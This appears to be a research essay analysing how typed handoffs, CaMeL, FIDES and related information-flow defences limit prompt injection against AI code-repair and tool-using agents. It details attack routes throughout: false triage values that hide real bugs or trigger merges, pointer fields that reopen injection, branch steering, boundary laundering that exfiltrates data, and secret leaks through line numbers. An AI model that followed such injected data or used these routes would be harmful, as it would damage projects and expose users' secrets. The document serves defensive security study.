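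The 90% success rate does not carry over directly to typed handoffs, because SWE-agent read the bug reports itself. Of the 51 reports, 29 depended on a harmful command or the contents of a new file, and a handoff has no field for either. The other 22 were meant to undo a security fix or cause pointless work, and mainly needed to direct the agent to some code. A handoff can do that, but it cannot include the report's argument for changing the code. The attacker's success rate through a schema could therefore be far below 90% but still well above zero for those two goals.

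### Values that trigger an action

The project's software reads the value of the next_step field and performs the action. Unlike with the fields that describe code, no model considers whether the value makes sense. The screening gate in the Microsoft repository, which looked for the values true and pass, worked the same way.

Suppose the untrusted text is a pull request description. If the attacker gets the reader to answer "run CI", the project's continuous integration service builds and tests the contributor's untrusted code on the project's machines. Przymus and colleagues warn that running untrusted tests can itself be an attack when the machine isn't properly isolated from secrets and other systems. The answer "merge" adds the code to the project.

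Typed fields protect the coding agent partly because an attacker cannot fit a program into them. In this case, the program is already in the pull request, and the attacker needs only one allowed value to trigger it. The value "close" does less damage when a bug report is false, but it hides a real bug when the report is genuine.

### Suppressed bugs

The triage fields also give an attacker a simple way to keep a flaw open. Suppose a user reports a real gap in can_delete, and the attacker adds a comment claiming that the problem is minor and already reported. The reader returns severity "low" and puts the number of an older issue in duplicate_of. The software then closes the report or moves it to the bottom of the queue.

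When a false comment leads a reader to dismiss a real bug, the mistake is hard to notice because it produces no patch for a reviewer to reject and no new test failure. A value that marks the report as a duplicate also looks ordinary, since duplicates make up as much as 49% of all bug reports, according to earlier research that Gloaguen and colleagues cite. None of the experiments on repair agents described so far measured how often this mistake happens.

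A bad patch can also hide a bug from later agents. In 150 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues first applied an inadequate fix written by a weaker model, then asked an agent to resolve the original issue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases and resolved 8.7% of the issues, compared with 27.3% on the same tasks without the inadequate fix. The agents had the full bug report, so the drop came from the misleading state of the code. If a false handoff leads to a superficial repair near a real bug, later agents may assume the bug is fixed.

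### Pointer values

The related_pull_request field makes ordinary prompt injection possible again if the attacker wrote the pull request it refers to. The argument for allowing integers is that a number cannot contain an instruction, but the coding agent uses this number to fetch the pull request and then reads its title, description, comments and code.

A value of this kind is a pointer value, meaning a number or identifier that refers to something else. Its safety depends on who can write what it refers to. In a project with 3,000 pull requests, a pull request number carries less than 12 bits, yet it can give the coding agent access to text of any length. If we judged the field only by its number of possible values, it would look about as harmless as file_index.

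A commit number has the same weakness. A reader might reasonably report which commit introduced a bug, and the coding agent would then look up that commit's message and changes. If the commit comes from a contributor's unmerged branch, the contributor wrote both. Merged commits are safer because a maintainer has accepted them, but maintainers usually check whether code works and may pay little attention to how a language model would read a comment or test file.

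*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a related failure in a defended agent tested on AgentDojo, a set of prompt-injection attacks on agents that use tools. Four of the 629 attacks still succeeded. In three of them, the defence correctly allowed the type of action, but the attacker had chosen the person or account that the action targeted. The rate is low, and the tasks did not involve repairing code. However, the failure has the same structure as a false pointer because the rules permitted the operation but did not establish whether its target belonged to the task.

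Jacob and colleagues' file_index largely avoids the problem, because software numbers the files in the project's own repository before the run begins. The same field would become unsafe if a project reused it to review pull requests and numbered the files on the contributor's branch. The contributor would then control the names and contents of some files. A file name can be a sentence, and the software that replaces the number with a path would pass that sentence to the coding agent.

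## Data-flow influence and control-flow influence

In the invented project, the value of file_index determines which file the coding agent opens, while the value of next_step determines whether a pull request merges at all. A program's data flow is the movement of values through it, and its control flow is the order in which its steps run. Several defences for AI agents give much stronger guarantees about control flow than about data flow, so a designer who adopts one has to know which kind of influence each field of a handoff has, although for some systems this has no clear answer.

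### Two integrity properties

An agent has control-flow integrity if every action it executes belongs to a plan made from trusted input alone. It has data-flow integrity if untrusted data can neither determine which permitted branch of that plan runs nor set the security-critical arguments of its actions. Both definitions follow Zingrillo and colleagues, who use them for agents that operate web pages.

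Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had already drawn the distinction in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. In their version, control-flow integrity means that the planner fixes which function calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Their other property, data flow security, protects every argument, while Zingrillo and colleagues protect only the critical ones. The narrower definition suits program repair better, because a bug report is useless to a repair agent if it cannot influence even the path of the file to open.

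Even the narrower definition is strict, since it rules out any untrusted influence on which branch runs. COBRA, the defence Zingrillo and colleagues built, is more permissive in practice. It lets an untrusted value select a branch if the resulting action stays within limits fixed beforehand.

The terms come from the security of ordinary software, where Abadi and colleagues introduced control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the original idea as restricting a program to the execution paths that a predefined policy permits. This stops an attacker from diverting the program into code of their choosing. But an attacker who can overwrite a stored flag that records whether the user is an administrator can make the program follow its own legitimate path for administrators, which the policy permits. Control-flow integrity does not prevent such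 non-control-data attacks, which Shuo Chen and colleagues described in 2005.

### An argument, a condition and a loop bound

The type of a value doesn't determine which kind of influence it has. Suppose the invented project's software asks the reader how many files a bug affects, and uses the answer three times:

```python
n = reader.ask(issue, "How many files are affected?")  # untrusted integer
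post_comment(issue, f"Files affected: {n}")            # argument

if n > 20:                                             # branch condition
    assign_to_maintainer()
else:
    start_coding_agent()

for i in range(n):                                     # loop bound
    run_full_test_suite()
```

If the reader returns 3, the comment contains a 3, the coding agent starts, and the tests run three times. If an attacker gets the reader to return 21, the coding agent never starts. A value of one million keeps the project's machines busy until somebody intervenes.

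The program has control-flow integrity in all of these cases, because its author wrote every call before anyone filed the issue. It lacks data-flow integrity, because the untrusted number determines the branch. Using the same number in the comment is harmless. A false count might mislead a person, but the argument isn't security-critical, as a recipient's address or the name of a branch to delete would be.

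A reviewer therefore has to classify each use of a value separately. A field that only fills in a comment today may later become a condition, for example when someone adds a rule for large bugs, without any change to the schema.

### Branch steering

Foerster and colleagues coined the term "branch steering" for attacks that supply false data to make an approved plan take the branch the attacker prefers. Their example is a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Plans for web tasks usually include an early step to find and dismiss such a notice, so the attacker can count on that step. The reader model finds the fake notice and reports its coordinates. The agent then clicks there and lands on the attacker's site without receiving a new instruction. In tests by Zingrillo and colleagues, branch steering succeeded in 89.5% of cases against an agent with separate planning and reading models.

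More flexible plans give the attacker more choices. Foerster and colleagues found that plans for AgentDojo, where tools return structured data, averaged 3.7 conditional branches. Their own plans for operating a computer averaged 39.7, because the planner had to prepare for whatever might appear on the screen. About half of the steps were fallbacks that didn't run on a given attempt. An attacker who triggers one of those fallbacks can make the agent take an action that the plan allows but the user never needed.

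This attack falls under data flow, even though someone who picks the branch controls the flow in the everyday sense. Peters-Gill and colleagues define a control-flow plan as a program that fixes the sequence of tool calls as a function of the values that tools return. For example, a parent agent might send a second agent one prepared request if a tool returns a certain value, and a different prepared request otherwise. An attacker who controls the value controls which request the parent sends. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and say that it does not violate control-flow integrity, because both requests were already in the plan.

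The definition is consistent, but the guarantee depends heavily on what the plan contains. If the plan includes a branch that merges a pull request, and an attacker triggers the merge by supplying a false value, the system still has control-flow integrity. A reviewer of a product that claims this guarantee should ask for the list of branches in the plan.

### CaMeL: a program written in advance

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which develops Willison's Dual LLM pattern by having the privileged model write a Python program for the whole task. The model writes it using only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. An interpreter then runs the program, which calls the quarantined model whenever it needs a fact from an untrusted text.

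The interpreter also records where each value came from and which other values it depends on. Before each tool call, it can check those records against a policy, such as one that forbids emailing private data to anyone without permission to read it. This tracking is a form of information-flow control, which the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes as governing how data may influence computation once a system has access to it.

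Suppose a CaMeL program for the invented project closes duplicate issues and passes every other issue to a maintainer. An attacker can get a genuine bug closed by making the quarantined model report it as a duplicate. The attacker can also influence the arguments of the program's calls, such as the text of a closing comment, unless a policy forbids it. But no value the model reports can make the program merge anything, because the program has no code that merges.

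The policies can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. It completed 32 of 48 attempts without the policies and 18 of 48 with them. Foerster et al. and Peters-Gill et al. switched the policies off in their experiments, so their results show what a fixed program achieves alone.

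Program repair is a poor fit for this design, because the planner would have to write the repair before anyone had looked at the bug. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final response solve it whatever the data contain. Forwarding the three latest emails is data-independent. Fixing a bug is far from data-independent, since the right edit depends on both the report and the code.

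CaMeL's plan can also change, because the privileged model writes a new program if the current one fails. Garby and colleagues point out that this retry loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks data. Error messages from the failed attempt may depend on untrusted values, and CaMeL censors them to limit the effect, but without a formal guarantee. An attacker who can make a program fail may therefore have some influence over its replacement.

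### Influence through a branch that does not run

When a program copies an untrusted value into an argument, the influence is an explicit flow. If the value only decides which statement runs, the result still depends on it, and the influence is an implicit flow. Implicit flows are very important for typed handoffs because a value such as "low" or "close" affects the result mainly by selecting which action the program takes.

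CaMeL tracks some implicit flows. Garby and colleagues describe a program that sends an email only if a customer's bank balance exceeds a threshold. Sending the email would reveal something about the balance, and CaMeL blocks it because the call depends on a condition that reads secret data. They found a gap when the condition controls an assignment to a variable instead of the call itself. CaMeL updates the variable's label, which records whether its value is secret or untrusted, only if the assignment runs.

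Their example concerns secrecy, but the same gap should affect integrity if CaMeL handles both kinds of label alike. Consider a program that may merge a pull request unless the reader reports a risk:

```python
may_merge = True
if handoff.risky:          # untrusted boolean
    may_merge = False
if may_merge:
    merge(pull_request)
```

An attacker who wants the merge gets the reader to answer false. The assignment inside the conditional doesn't run, so may_merge keeps its original value and "trusted" label. A policy that allows merging only when may_merge is trusted would allow this merge, even though the attacker's boolean decided the outcome.

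Garby and colleagues needed two such assignments in a row because they wanted a variable that always equalled the secret while appearing public. An attacker targeting integrity needs only one outcome, so one assignment is enough. Fenton described this classic weakness long before language models existed. A runtime monitor cannot record the effect of a statement that never ran.

The attacker can't write this pattern into a CaMeL program, because the privileged model writes the program from trusted input. But programmers often default to "yes" and change it to "no" when a warning appears, and a model trained on their code may do the same. Defaulting to "no" prevents this particular problem. If may_merge starts as False and only a favourable report sets it to True, the assignment runs whenever the attacker succeeds and gives the variable the untrusted label.

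Garby and colleagues give a more general answer with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Its interpreter gives the result of a conditional the same label as the condition, whichever branch runs, and halts any program that would otherwise lose track of an influence. They used a proof checker to prove its central security property, a form of noninterference. A program that needs to act on an untrusted value must explicitly endorse it, which means deliberately treating it as trusted for a stated purpose. In their example, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few categories, and the program endorses the category so it can be used as the subject line of a reply. The sender can still choose among the categories, but a reviewer can find the line of code that permits this.

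An agent written in LLMbda completed 36 of the 48 banking attempts with GPT-5.2. Across three models, it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It had permission to write endorsements into its own programs before it saw any untrusted data. Removing that permission reduced the completed attempts from 36 to 30 with one of the other models and from 31 to 26 with another. The 16 tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that some ordinary work requires a system to act on what strangers have written.

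### FIDES: one step at a time

In FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, the planner chooses one action, receives the result, and then chooses the next, rather than writing a complete program. If part of a result is untrusted, software hides that part in an opaque variable, as in the Dual LLM pattern.

This is enough until the next action depends on what the variable contains. Costa and colleagues consider a user who wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar event. FIDES can do this in five steps:

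1. The planner calls the email tool, and software hides the emails in a variable.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request and requires a boolean answer.
3. The planner reveals that boolean to itself.
4. If it is true, the planner asks the quarantined model for the details of the meeting, which stay hidden in a second variable.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable.

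Whoever wrote the emails can decide whether the event appears and what it contains. The basic rule that Costa and colleagues apply to their examples requires the model to generate every tool call from trusted inputs, so it would reject step 5. They concede that the revealed boolean breaks this rule and propose a weaker one that accepts it, since a single boolean is unlikely to carry an injected instruction. The planner can also request one of several listed tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email, which is how the invented project's next_step field works.

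A reviewer can read both branches of a CaMeL program before it runs. In FIDES, the planner generates the actions that follow a "yes" only after it receives the "yes". The attacker supplies only one bit, and the planner interprets it using a trusted request, but no one can list in advance everything that the bit might lead to.

To control such answers, FIDES attaches a type to each label and orders the types by how much information they can carry. A boolean ranks below an enumerated value, which ranks below free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted boolean where it would refuse an untrusted string. However, the ordering doesn't account for repeated answers, because combining two booleans under Costa and colleagues' rule produces the label "boolean" again. A planner that reveals ten yes-or-no answers has received up to ten bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 cases, but its label is still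 "boolean", the type for a single bit.

FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when its policies were on. This result doesn't cover revealed booleans, because Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of the tested version. They said most of the tasks didn't need them, though by their own classification more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks were data-dependent. The formal guarantee, which concerns secrets, is also limited, since it covers explicit flows but deliberately leaves out implicit ones. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking both would essentially mean forbidding an agent that has read something secret to call any tool with publicly visible effects.

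Garby and colleagues find each of these choices defensible. They object that when FIDES admits a small value on a given run, nobody can tell whether it is the exception the designer intended or a real leak.

### False data that becomes an instruction

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) separates prompt injection from data injection, in which the attacker's text contains only information and the agent does the harm while trying to help its user. The paper then divides data injection by the route the information takes.

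Unsafe data flow occurs when untrusted data reaches a tool's arguments or the final answer. For example, an agent might email a news summary that includes a phishing link from a hostile article. Unsafe control flow occurs when the agent treats untrusted data as a prompt and lets it determine the next action. In one example, a user asks an agent to find the installation guide for a program and follow it. The agent finds a fake guide and runs the attacker's script. The fake guide contains no instruction to override the user's request, because the user had already asked the agent to follow a guide.

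This case shows that an attacker can break control-flow integrity without a conventional prompt injection. The agent ran the script even though it was not part of any plan made from trusted input.

Prompt Flow Integrity, the defence that Kim and colleagues propose, checks for data-flow and control-flow influence separately. Software replaces untrusted data with identifiers, much as FIDES does with variables. The data-flow check alerts the user when an identifier appears in an operation that the untrusted part of the system couldn't perform itself. The control-flow check alerts the user when the planner requests to read untrusted data as a prompt, which it is instructed to do whenever it needs that data to choose its next action.

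By that standard, a bug category that helps a coding agent decide what to do next would require a person's approval, even though it comes from a list of 52 allowed strings. A repair system that runs unattended has no one to give that approval. Even when someone is available, Costa and colleagues warn, frequent requests for approval can lead to fatigue, and a maintainer who sees the words "race condition" has little basis for refusing.

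### When one agent's output becomes another's instructions

Systems that divide work among several agents can lose control-flow integrity when one agent passes a request to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, all running GPT-5.2. The main agent had to get job applications from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to a colleague over Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. It didn't change the programs of the main agent or the database agent, but the main agent included the summary in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

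They call this boundary laundering. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The receiving planner reads only the instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests with five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against the separately protected agents used boundary laundering.

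Jacob and colleagues' repair system has the same kind of boundary, where the planner's prose plan becomes part of the coding agent's instructions. Under multi-CaMeL's rule, the interpreter would reject the plan because its contents depend on values taken from an untrusted bug report. Jacob and colleagues consider the plan safe because typed values cannot carry an injected command into it. These positions are compatible because the attacker may well have decided what the plan is about, even though it probably contains no sentence that the attacker wrote.

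### A coding agent that replans freely

At every turn, the coding agent in that system reads a prompt containing the handoff, the repair plan and the results of its earlier commands, then writes another shell command. It has no program fixed in advance and no policy that checks each step, and any legitimate shell command is allowed. Kim and colleagues note that code determines the behaviour of ordinary software, whereas an agent generates its behaviour from prompts as it runs.

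A bug category therefore arrives as data but changes which commands the agent runs. The agent may respond to "race condition" by running the same test many times and adding a lock, whereas with "flawed test" it may run the test once and rewrite it. The file number has the same effect, because the agent chooses its next command partly based on the code it has just read.

The value "flawed test" would have different consequences in each of the three designs:

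| Design | What happens after the reader reports "flawed test" | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | the program takes the branch its planner wrote for that category, such as notifying whoever maintains the tests | the branches in the program, and any policies on its tool calls |
| FIDES | if a policy lets the planner act on the category, the planner chooses its next tool call in light of it | the policy check before each tool call |
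| Jacob and colleagues' coding agent | the model may read, run and edit different files for the rest of the task | the model's judgement, and whatever restricts its shell |

FIDES assumes that anything in a model's context may have influenced its output, so the output inherits the context's labels. Under that rule, every command this coding agent issued after the handoff would count as untrusted, and a policy that required trusted commands would stop the agent at its first edit. To let the agent work, the policy would have to accept the entire handoff. A handoff with a single code region carries about 41 bits, compared with one bit for the boolean in the meeting example.

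The system can be described as having control-flow integrity, but only at the level of its stages. The reader runs first, then the planner, the judge and the coding agent, and no value in the handoff can add a stage. However, the approved coding stage lets the agent run shell commands until it has a patch, which permits nearly everything a reviewer would worry about.

The attacker still can't dictate a command. The model composes each command from its task, the repository and the handoff, so the attacker can only push it towards some of the actions it might plausibly take. Experiments are needed to measure how far a category and a line range can push the model, and the answer may differ between models.

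How far a false value can misdirect an agent also depends on the actions available to it. In Jacob and colleagues' scheduling agent, the reader reports a list of time slots, and the privileged model can then either reply to the email or end the conversation and book the meeting. That model replans freely too, but a false time slot can only make it choose the wrong action or the wrong hour. The coding agent receives values under the same type restrictions, but it has a shell, so a false value can lead it to a much wider range of wrong actions.

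## The integrity guarantees that remain

A coding agent that can run any shell command has control-flow integrity only at the level of its stages, and it lacks data-flow integrity. Typed handoffs still guarantee limits on how an attacker can influence such an agent.

### A formal statement

Let T be the trusted input, which includes the developer's prompt and the repository. Let d be the untrusted bug report. The reader R turns the report into a handoff v from the choice set V, and everything behind the handoff, written A, works from T and v alone:

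v = R(T, d), where v is in V

outcome = A(T, v)

The bug report d doesn't appear in the second line. Two reports that produce the same handoff therefore lead to the same outcome, or the same outcome probabilities if the models behave randomly. An attacker who writes ten pages of persuasive text can do no more to the coding agent than one who types v directly.

Jacob and colleagues' system passes one more untrusted value, the judge's plan number. The judge picks this number after the planner has written its plans, so the attacker's influence over it can depend on what the plans contain. A worst-case analysis should assume that the judge always picks the most harmful of the three plans.

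The formula describes a real system only if the attacker has no other route to the coding agent. Designers easily miss such routes. Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer's *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications* gives the example of an untrusted user who can change the settings of a server's remote-login program through a scheduled script. In a repair system, the route might be a build cache that the reader and the coding agent share, or an error message that quotes the bug report when the reader's answer is invalid. The attacker may also be able to make the reader fail, so V should include "no valid handoff".

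Under these conditions, the attacker's text stays out of the coding agent's context, as long as no pointer value leads back to it and the repository doesn't already contain it. The text may still survive elsewhere. In Jacob and colleagues' scheduling agent, the reader puts a description of the meeting into an opaque variable, and the privileged model adds it to the calendar entry without reading it. Another assistant that read the calendar later would receive whatever the email's sender had put in the description.

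### When the guarantee excludes harm

Suppose a project lists the outcomes it considers harmful, such as a patch that loosens an access check. If A were deterministic, the system could guarantee that no harmful outcome occurs only if A(T, v) were harmless for every v in V. A single harmful handoff among 2.6 trillion would break the guarantee, because we assume the attacker can choose it.

Language models behave randomly, so each handoff has a probability of harm, p(v). The relevant measure is the largest of these probabilities:

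worst-case risk = max p(v) over all v in V

An attacker may not be able to force a particular handoff. If a hostile report leads the reader to each handoff v with probability q(v), the overall risk is the sum of q(v) × p(v). This is a weighted average of the individual risks p(v), so the largest of them is an upper bound however well or badly the reader resists the attacker.

The risk in normal use can be far lower than the maximum. Suppose a malicious pull request is waiting in the invented project, and a next_step value of "repair" leads to harm in 1% of runs, while "merge" leads to harm in all of them. If the reader nearly always answers "repair", the risk estimated from months of operation would be about 1%, although the worst-case risk is 100%.

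The 0% attack success rate in Jacob and colleagues' experiment concerns one harm, the creation of a file called pipipi.py. No handoff makes that outcome likely, so its maximum probability across handoffs is probably close to zero. The experiment did not measure the maximum probability that the patch loosens an access check. Estimating that requires tests with hostile handoffs.

### Noninterference

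The classical way to guarantee that an attacker has no influence at all is noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, define it for a system that several groups of people use. One group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Formally, group G does not interfere with group G′ if

wᵤ = p(w)ᵤ for every history w and every user u in G′.

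Here w is a list of commands, each paired with the user who gave it, and wᵤ is what user u sees after those commands. The list p(w) is w with G's commands deleted.

In the invented project, let G be the strangers who file issues and G′ the maintainers who receive patches. Noninterference requires that the maintainers receive exactly the same patches even if we delete every issue a stranger ever filed. If a system repairs the missing page of search results because a stranger reported it, that alone violates noninterference.

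Even with a small, well-designed schema, noninterference fails if a single boolean affects one of the agent's actions. Suppose two bug reports lead to handoffs v₁ and v₂, and the agent acts differently on them, so that A(T, v₁) ≠ A(T, v₂). T is the same in both cases, so the untrusted report must have caused the difference, and noninterference fails. To preserve noninterference, the agent would have to act the same way on every handoff the reader could return, which would make the handoff useless.

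Jacob and colleagues note that with an empty handoff, their design reduces to standard privilege separation. V then has one member, so the content of a report can't influence the agent, but the agent has to guess which bug to fix.

Garby and colleagues extend noninterference to random models. Under their definition, changing the untrusted input must not change the probabilities of the trusted outcomes, except by affecting whether the program finishes. They measure this exception by adding up the differences in probability over all the trusted outcomes and halving the total. The result can't exceed the average of the two inputs' probabilities of not finishing. If the program fails to finish in 4% of runs on one input and 10% on another, the limit is 7 percentage points. The exception helps an attacker who wants a bug to stay unfixed, because a program that fails to finish whenever it reads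 a hostile comment can satisfy the definition without repairing anything.

Noninterference also doesn't guarantee that the result is right. A program that ignores all bug reports and deletes the test suite every night satisfies it. In *Information Integrity Policies*, Li, Mao and Zdancewic contrast noninterference with correctness, which requires a program to give the specified output for every input.

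### Biba's integrity levels

The best-known policy in Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, a 1977 MITRE report for the US Air Force, gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level. A program may not write data above its own level or read data below it, as *Invitation to Cybersecurity* summarizes the rules. The restriction on reading prevents unreliable data from contaminating the work of a more trusted program.

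Biba's strict policy forbids the coding agent from reading file_index. The number comes from a stranger's report, so it has a low integrity level, while an agent that edits the project's code needs a high one. Noninterference forbids the handoff for much the same reason.

A more lenient version, the low-water mark policy, lets the agent read the number but lowers the agent's integrity level to match. The agent may then write only low-integrity data. A repair system could sensibly work this way, letting the agent propose a patch on a separate branch but not change the main branch. The patch stays at the bug report's level until a maintainer accepts it. The policy doesn't improve the patch, but it prevents people and software from treating it as the project's own work too early.

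### Well-formed transactions

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson proposed a model of integrity based on commercial bookkeeping. In their model, users may change important data only through approved procedures, called well-formed transactions, which keep the data in a valid state. A procedure that receives untrusted input must either convert it into valid data or reject it. Shankar and colleagues consider this notion of integrity useful because it lets trusted programs accept outside input.

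It suits the fields start_line and end_line well. A transaction could require that

1 ≤ start_line ≤ end_line ≤ the number of lines in the file.

The check accepts lines 88–97 of the pagination file and rejects 97–88. It also accepts lines 14–15 of the permissions file, since they exist and are in the right order. It confirms that the handoff refers to real code, but not that the code has a bug.

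Clark and Wilson also wanted separation of duty, which requires several people to cooperate on an important change so that no single person can forge it. Li and colleagues point out that this helps only if the parties are noninterfering in some sense. If the reader proposes "merge" for next_step and a second model must agree after reading the same pull request description, one piece of hostile text could deceive both. Jacob and colleagues' judge reads the same bug report as the reader, so it is a poor independent check on the reader, and a maintainer who reads the diff is a better one.

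### Endorsement

A system that lets untrusted values affect its actions needs endorsement. Li and colleagues illustrate endorsement with a short function in Jif, a version of Java that tracks information flow. The function takes an integer that anyone could have written, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and marks the result as trusted by a user called Alice. The compiler accepts the endorsement only if the code runs with Alice's authority.

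The same two requirements apply to bug_category. Software checks that the value is one of the 52 permitted strings, and the maintainers, who have authority over the repository, decide what the coding agent may use it for. They might approve it as a clue about what kind of fault to look for. One of the 52 categories is "missing feature or functionality", and somebody might later write a rule that closes every report in that category as a feature request. The maintainers would need to approve that use separately, because a wrong category could then hide a bug rather than just waste some of the agent's time.

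Goguen and Meseguer had a related worry about "trusted processes", the parts of a system that are allowed to violate its general security policy. They thought it unnecessarily dangerous to leave these processes unrestricted, and preferred to specify precisely what each could do. A handoff that the coding agent may use for any purpose is closer to the arrangement they warned against.

Endorsement weakens a program's integrity guarantees. Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, describe it as a continuing challenge to define what security a program still guarantees once it contains exceptions such as endorsement. Garby and colleagues give a partial answer for programs in their language, LLMbda. Endorsing one of n categories gives the attacker at most log₂ n bits of influence. They also prove that endorsing untrusted data cannot weaken the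 protection of secrets, whatever the attacker supplies, but they don't claim noninterference for integrity after an endorsement. Their proof doesn't apply to a coding agent with an ordinary shell.

### Values that release secrets

A false handoff can also cause a leak. Suppose the invented project keeps its code private but accepts bug reports from the public, and its software quotes the suspected lines in a public reply. An attacker who gets the reader to report the file_index of a configuration file and the number of the line that holds a database password will see the password in the reply, even though the handoff contains only integers.

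Robust declassification rules this out. Zdancewic and Myers proposed that attackers should have no influence over declassification, the deliberate release of secret information. In *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, Cecchetti, Myers and Arden require that if one attack doesn't reveal a secret, no other attack will. The public reply fails this test because a handoff that names the configuration file reveals the password, while one that names the pagination file doesn't. The project could meet the requirement by having a maintainer choose which lines to publish.

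*Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic) also considers a weaker property, qualified robustness, for systems that must give untrusted values some influence over a release. For example, a project might let the reader choose among lines a maintainer has already approved for publication.

Cecchetti and colleagues add a matching rule for endorsement. In their example, a password checker endorses a user's guess and compares it with the stored password. If faulty code elsewhere passes the stored password to the checker as the guess, anyone can log in, because the checker treats the secret as if the user had supplied it. Their rule, transparent endorsement, forbids a program from endorsing information that its supposed provider could not have seen. Together, this rule and robust declassification are called nonmalleable information flow.

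The duplicate_of field can break the rule. Suppose the reader can see confidential reports of security flaws, as Jacob and colleagues' design allows. A stranger describes a suspected flaw, and the reader returns the number of a confidential report about it. The project's software then closes the issue and publicly names the duplicate. The stranger now knows that the flaw is real and that the maintainers haven't announced it. The software endorsed the number as part of the stranger's report, although the stranger could not have known it. If a handoff has public effects, the reader should see only what the reporter could see.

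### Measuring the influence

A system that can't prevent untrusted influence may still be able to limit it. Clarkson and Schneider define contamination as the amount of untrusted influence on the final output, which may be less than the handoff could carry.

Take the severity field. If its three values are equally likely, it carries 1.6 bits. Now suppose the maintainers' queue treats "low" and "medium" alike. The order of the queue then depends only on whether the value was "high", and the contamination falls to

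−(1/3) log₂(1/3) − (2/3) log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.92 bits.

If the project ignores the field, the contamination is zero. Similarly, a handoff with one code region can contribute at most 41 bits to the patch.

Clarkson and Schneider use three one-line programs to show how contamination differs from suppression, the loss of information about the correct output. Each has a counterpart in the code_regions field:

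| Program's output | What happens in code_regions | Contamination | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| the correct value and the attacker's value, side by side | the list contains the faulty lines and a region the attacker wanted | yes | no |
| the correct value scrambled by random noise | the reader names the wrong file by mistake, with no attacker involved | no | yes |
| the correct value scrambled by the attacker's value | the attacker's region replaces the faulty lines | yes | yes |

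The coding agent can still find the bug in the first case, but in the other two it has to do so without help from the handoff.

### "Guaranteed to be safe"

Jacob and colleagues' claim that the final patch is "guaranteed to be safe" rests on a short argument:

1. The handoff contains only numbers, booleans and approved strings, so it cannot contain an injected instruction.
2. The planner works from the handoff and a clean repository, so its plans are free of injection too.
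3. The coding agent receives only the handoff and a plan, so the patch it writes is safe.

The first step is sound if the lists are short and no value points to text the attacker wrote. The second is true of injected text, which stays with the reader, but not of an injection's effects, which reach the planner through the handoff. Jacob and colleagues write that the planner's result "could not have been impacted by an injection", but an injection that makes the reader name the wrong file changes what the planner writes about.

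The third step also assumes that a coding agent never writes a harmful patch if its inputs contain no injection. But the agent can write incorrect patches without an injection, since the defended agent failed the benchmark's tests on 99 of 180 tasks when nobody was attacking it. It may also write harmful ones. If the handoff describes a sound access check as faulty logic, the agent may loosen the check while doing exactly what its prompt asks. The argument therefore supports the conclusion that the coding agent receives no instructions from the attacker, but it doesn't show that the patch is correct or harmless.

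Jacob and colleagues could reasonably reply that they openly exclude misleading input from their threat model. If "safe" means "free of prompt injection", the claim nearly restates their definition. But a reader who sees the sentence alone will probably take "safe" in its ordinary sense. Biba's MITRE report used a broader notion of integrity, listing false data among the ways one part of a system can improperly change the behaviour of another.

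Instructions and misinformation are also hard to separate in practice. In the shopping experiment, the injected review combined a false claim that the product was a banned substance with an order to leave the page immediately. The claim gave the agent a reason to obey the order. This attack changed the undefended agent's choice in 31.7% of the cases where it would otherwise have selected the product.

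Even so, keeping out arbitrary instructions is a substantial gain. An attacker who can instruct an undefended coding agent may ask for any file or shell command. With the typed handoff, the attacker has to find a harmful action that the agent might take on its own after receiving a wrong location and category. The defence also protected secrets in the scheduling agent, which revealed private calendar details in 63% of email exchanges with a malicious recipient without the defence and in none with it.

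The table below applies these properties to Jacob and colleagues' repair system, together with the extra fields of the invented project.

| Property | Status | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker affects the coding agent only through the handoff and the plan number | Holds under a condition | the reader and the coding agent share no caches, logs or error messages |
| No attacker-written text reaches the coding agent | Holds under a condition | lists are short, no pointer leads to such text, and the repository contains none |
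| One handoff carries at most log₂ of the size of V in bits | Holds | this follows from the definition of V, if V is finite |
| No value can add a stage to the system | Holds | the designer fixed the stages beforehand |
| Noninterference | Does not hold | useful values change what the agent does |
| Data-flow integrity | Does not hold | the handoff influences which files the agent edits |
| Biba's strict integrity policy | Does not hold | a trusted agent reads values from an untrusted source |
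| Reported code regions exist | Holds under a condition | software checks file numbers and line ranges |
| Reported code regions contain the bug | Does not hold | a false region can have a valid form |
| Robust declassification | Holds under a condition | untrusted values don't influence which secrets the system publishes |
| Transparent endorsement | Holds under a condition | the reader sees nothing that the reporter couldn't see |
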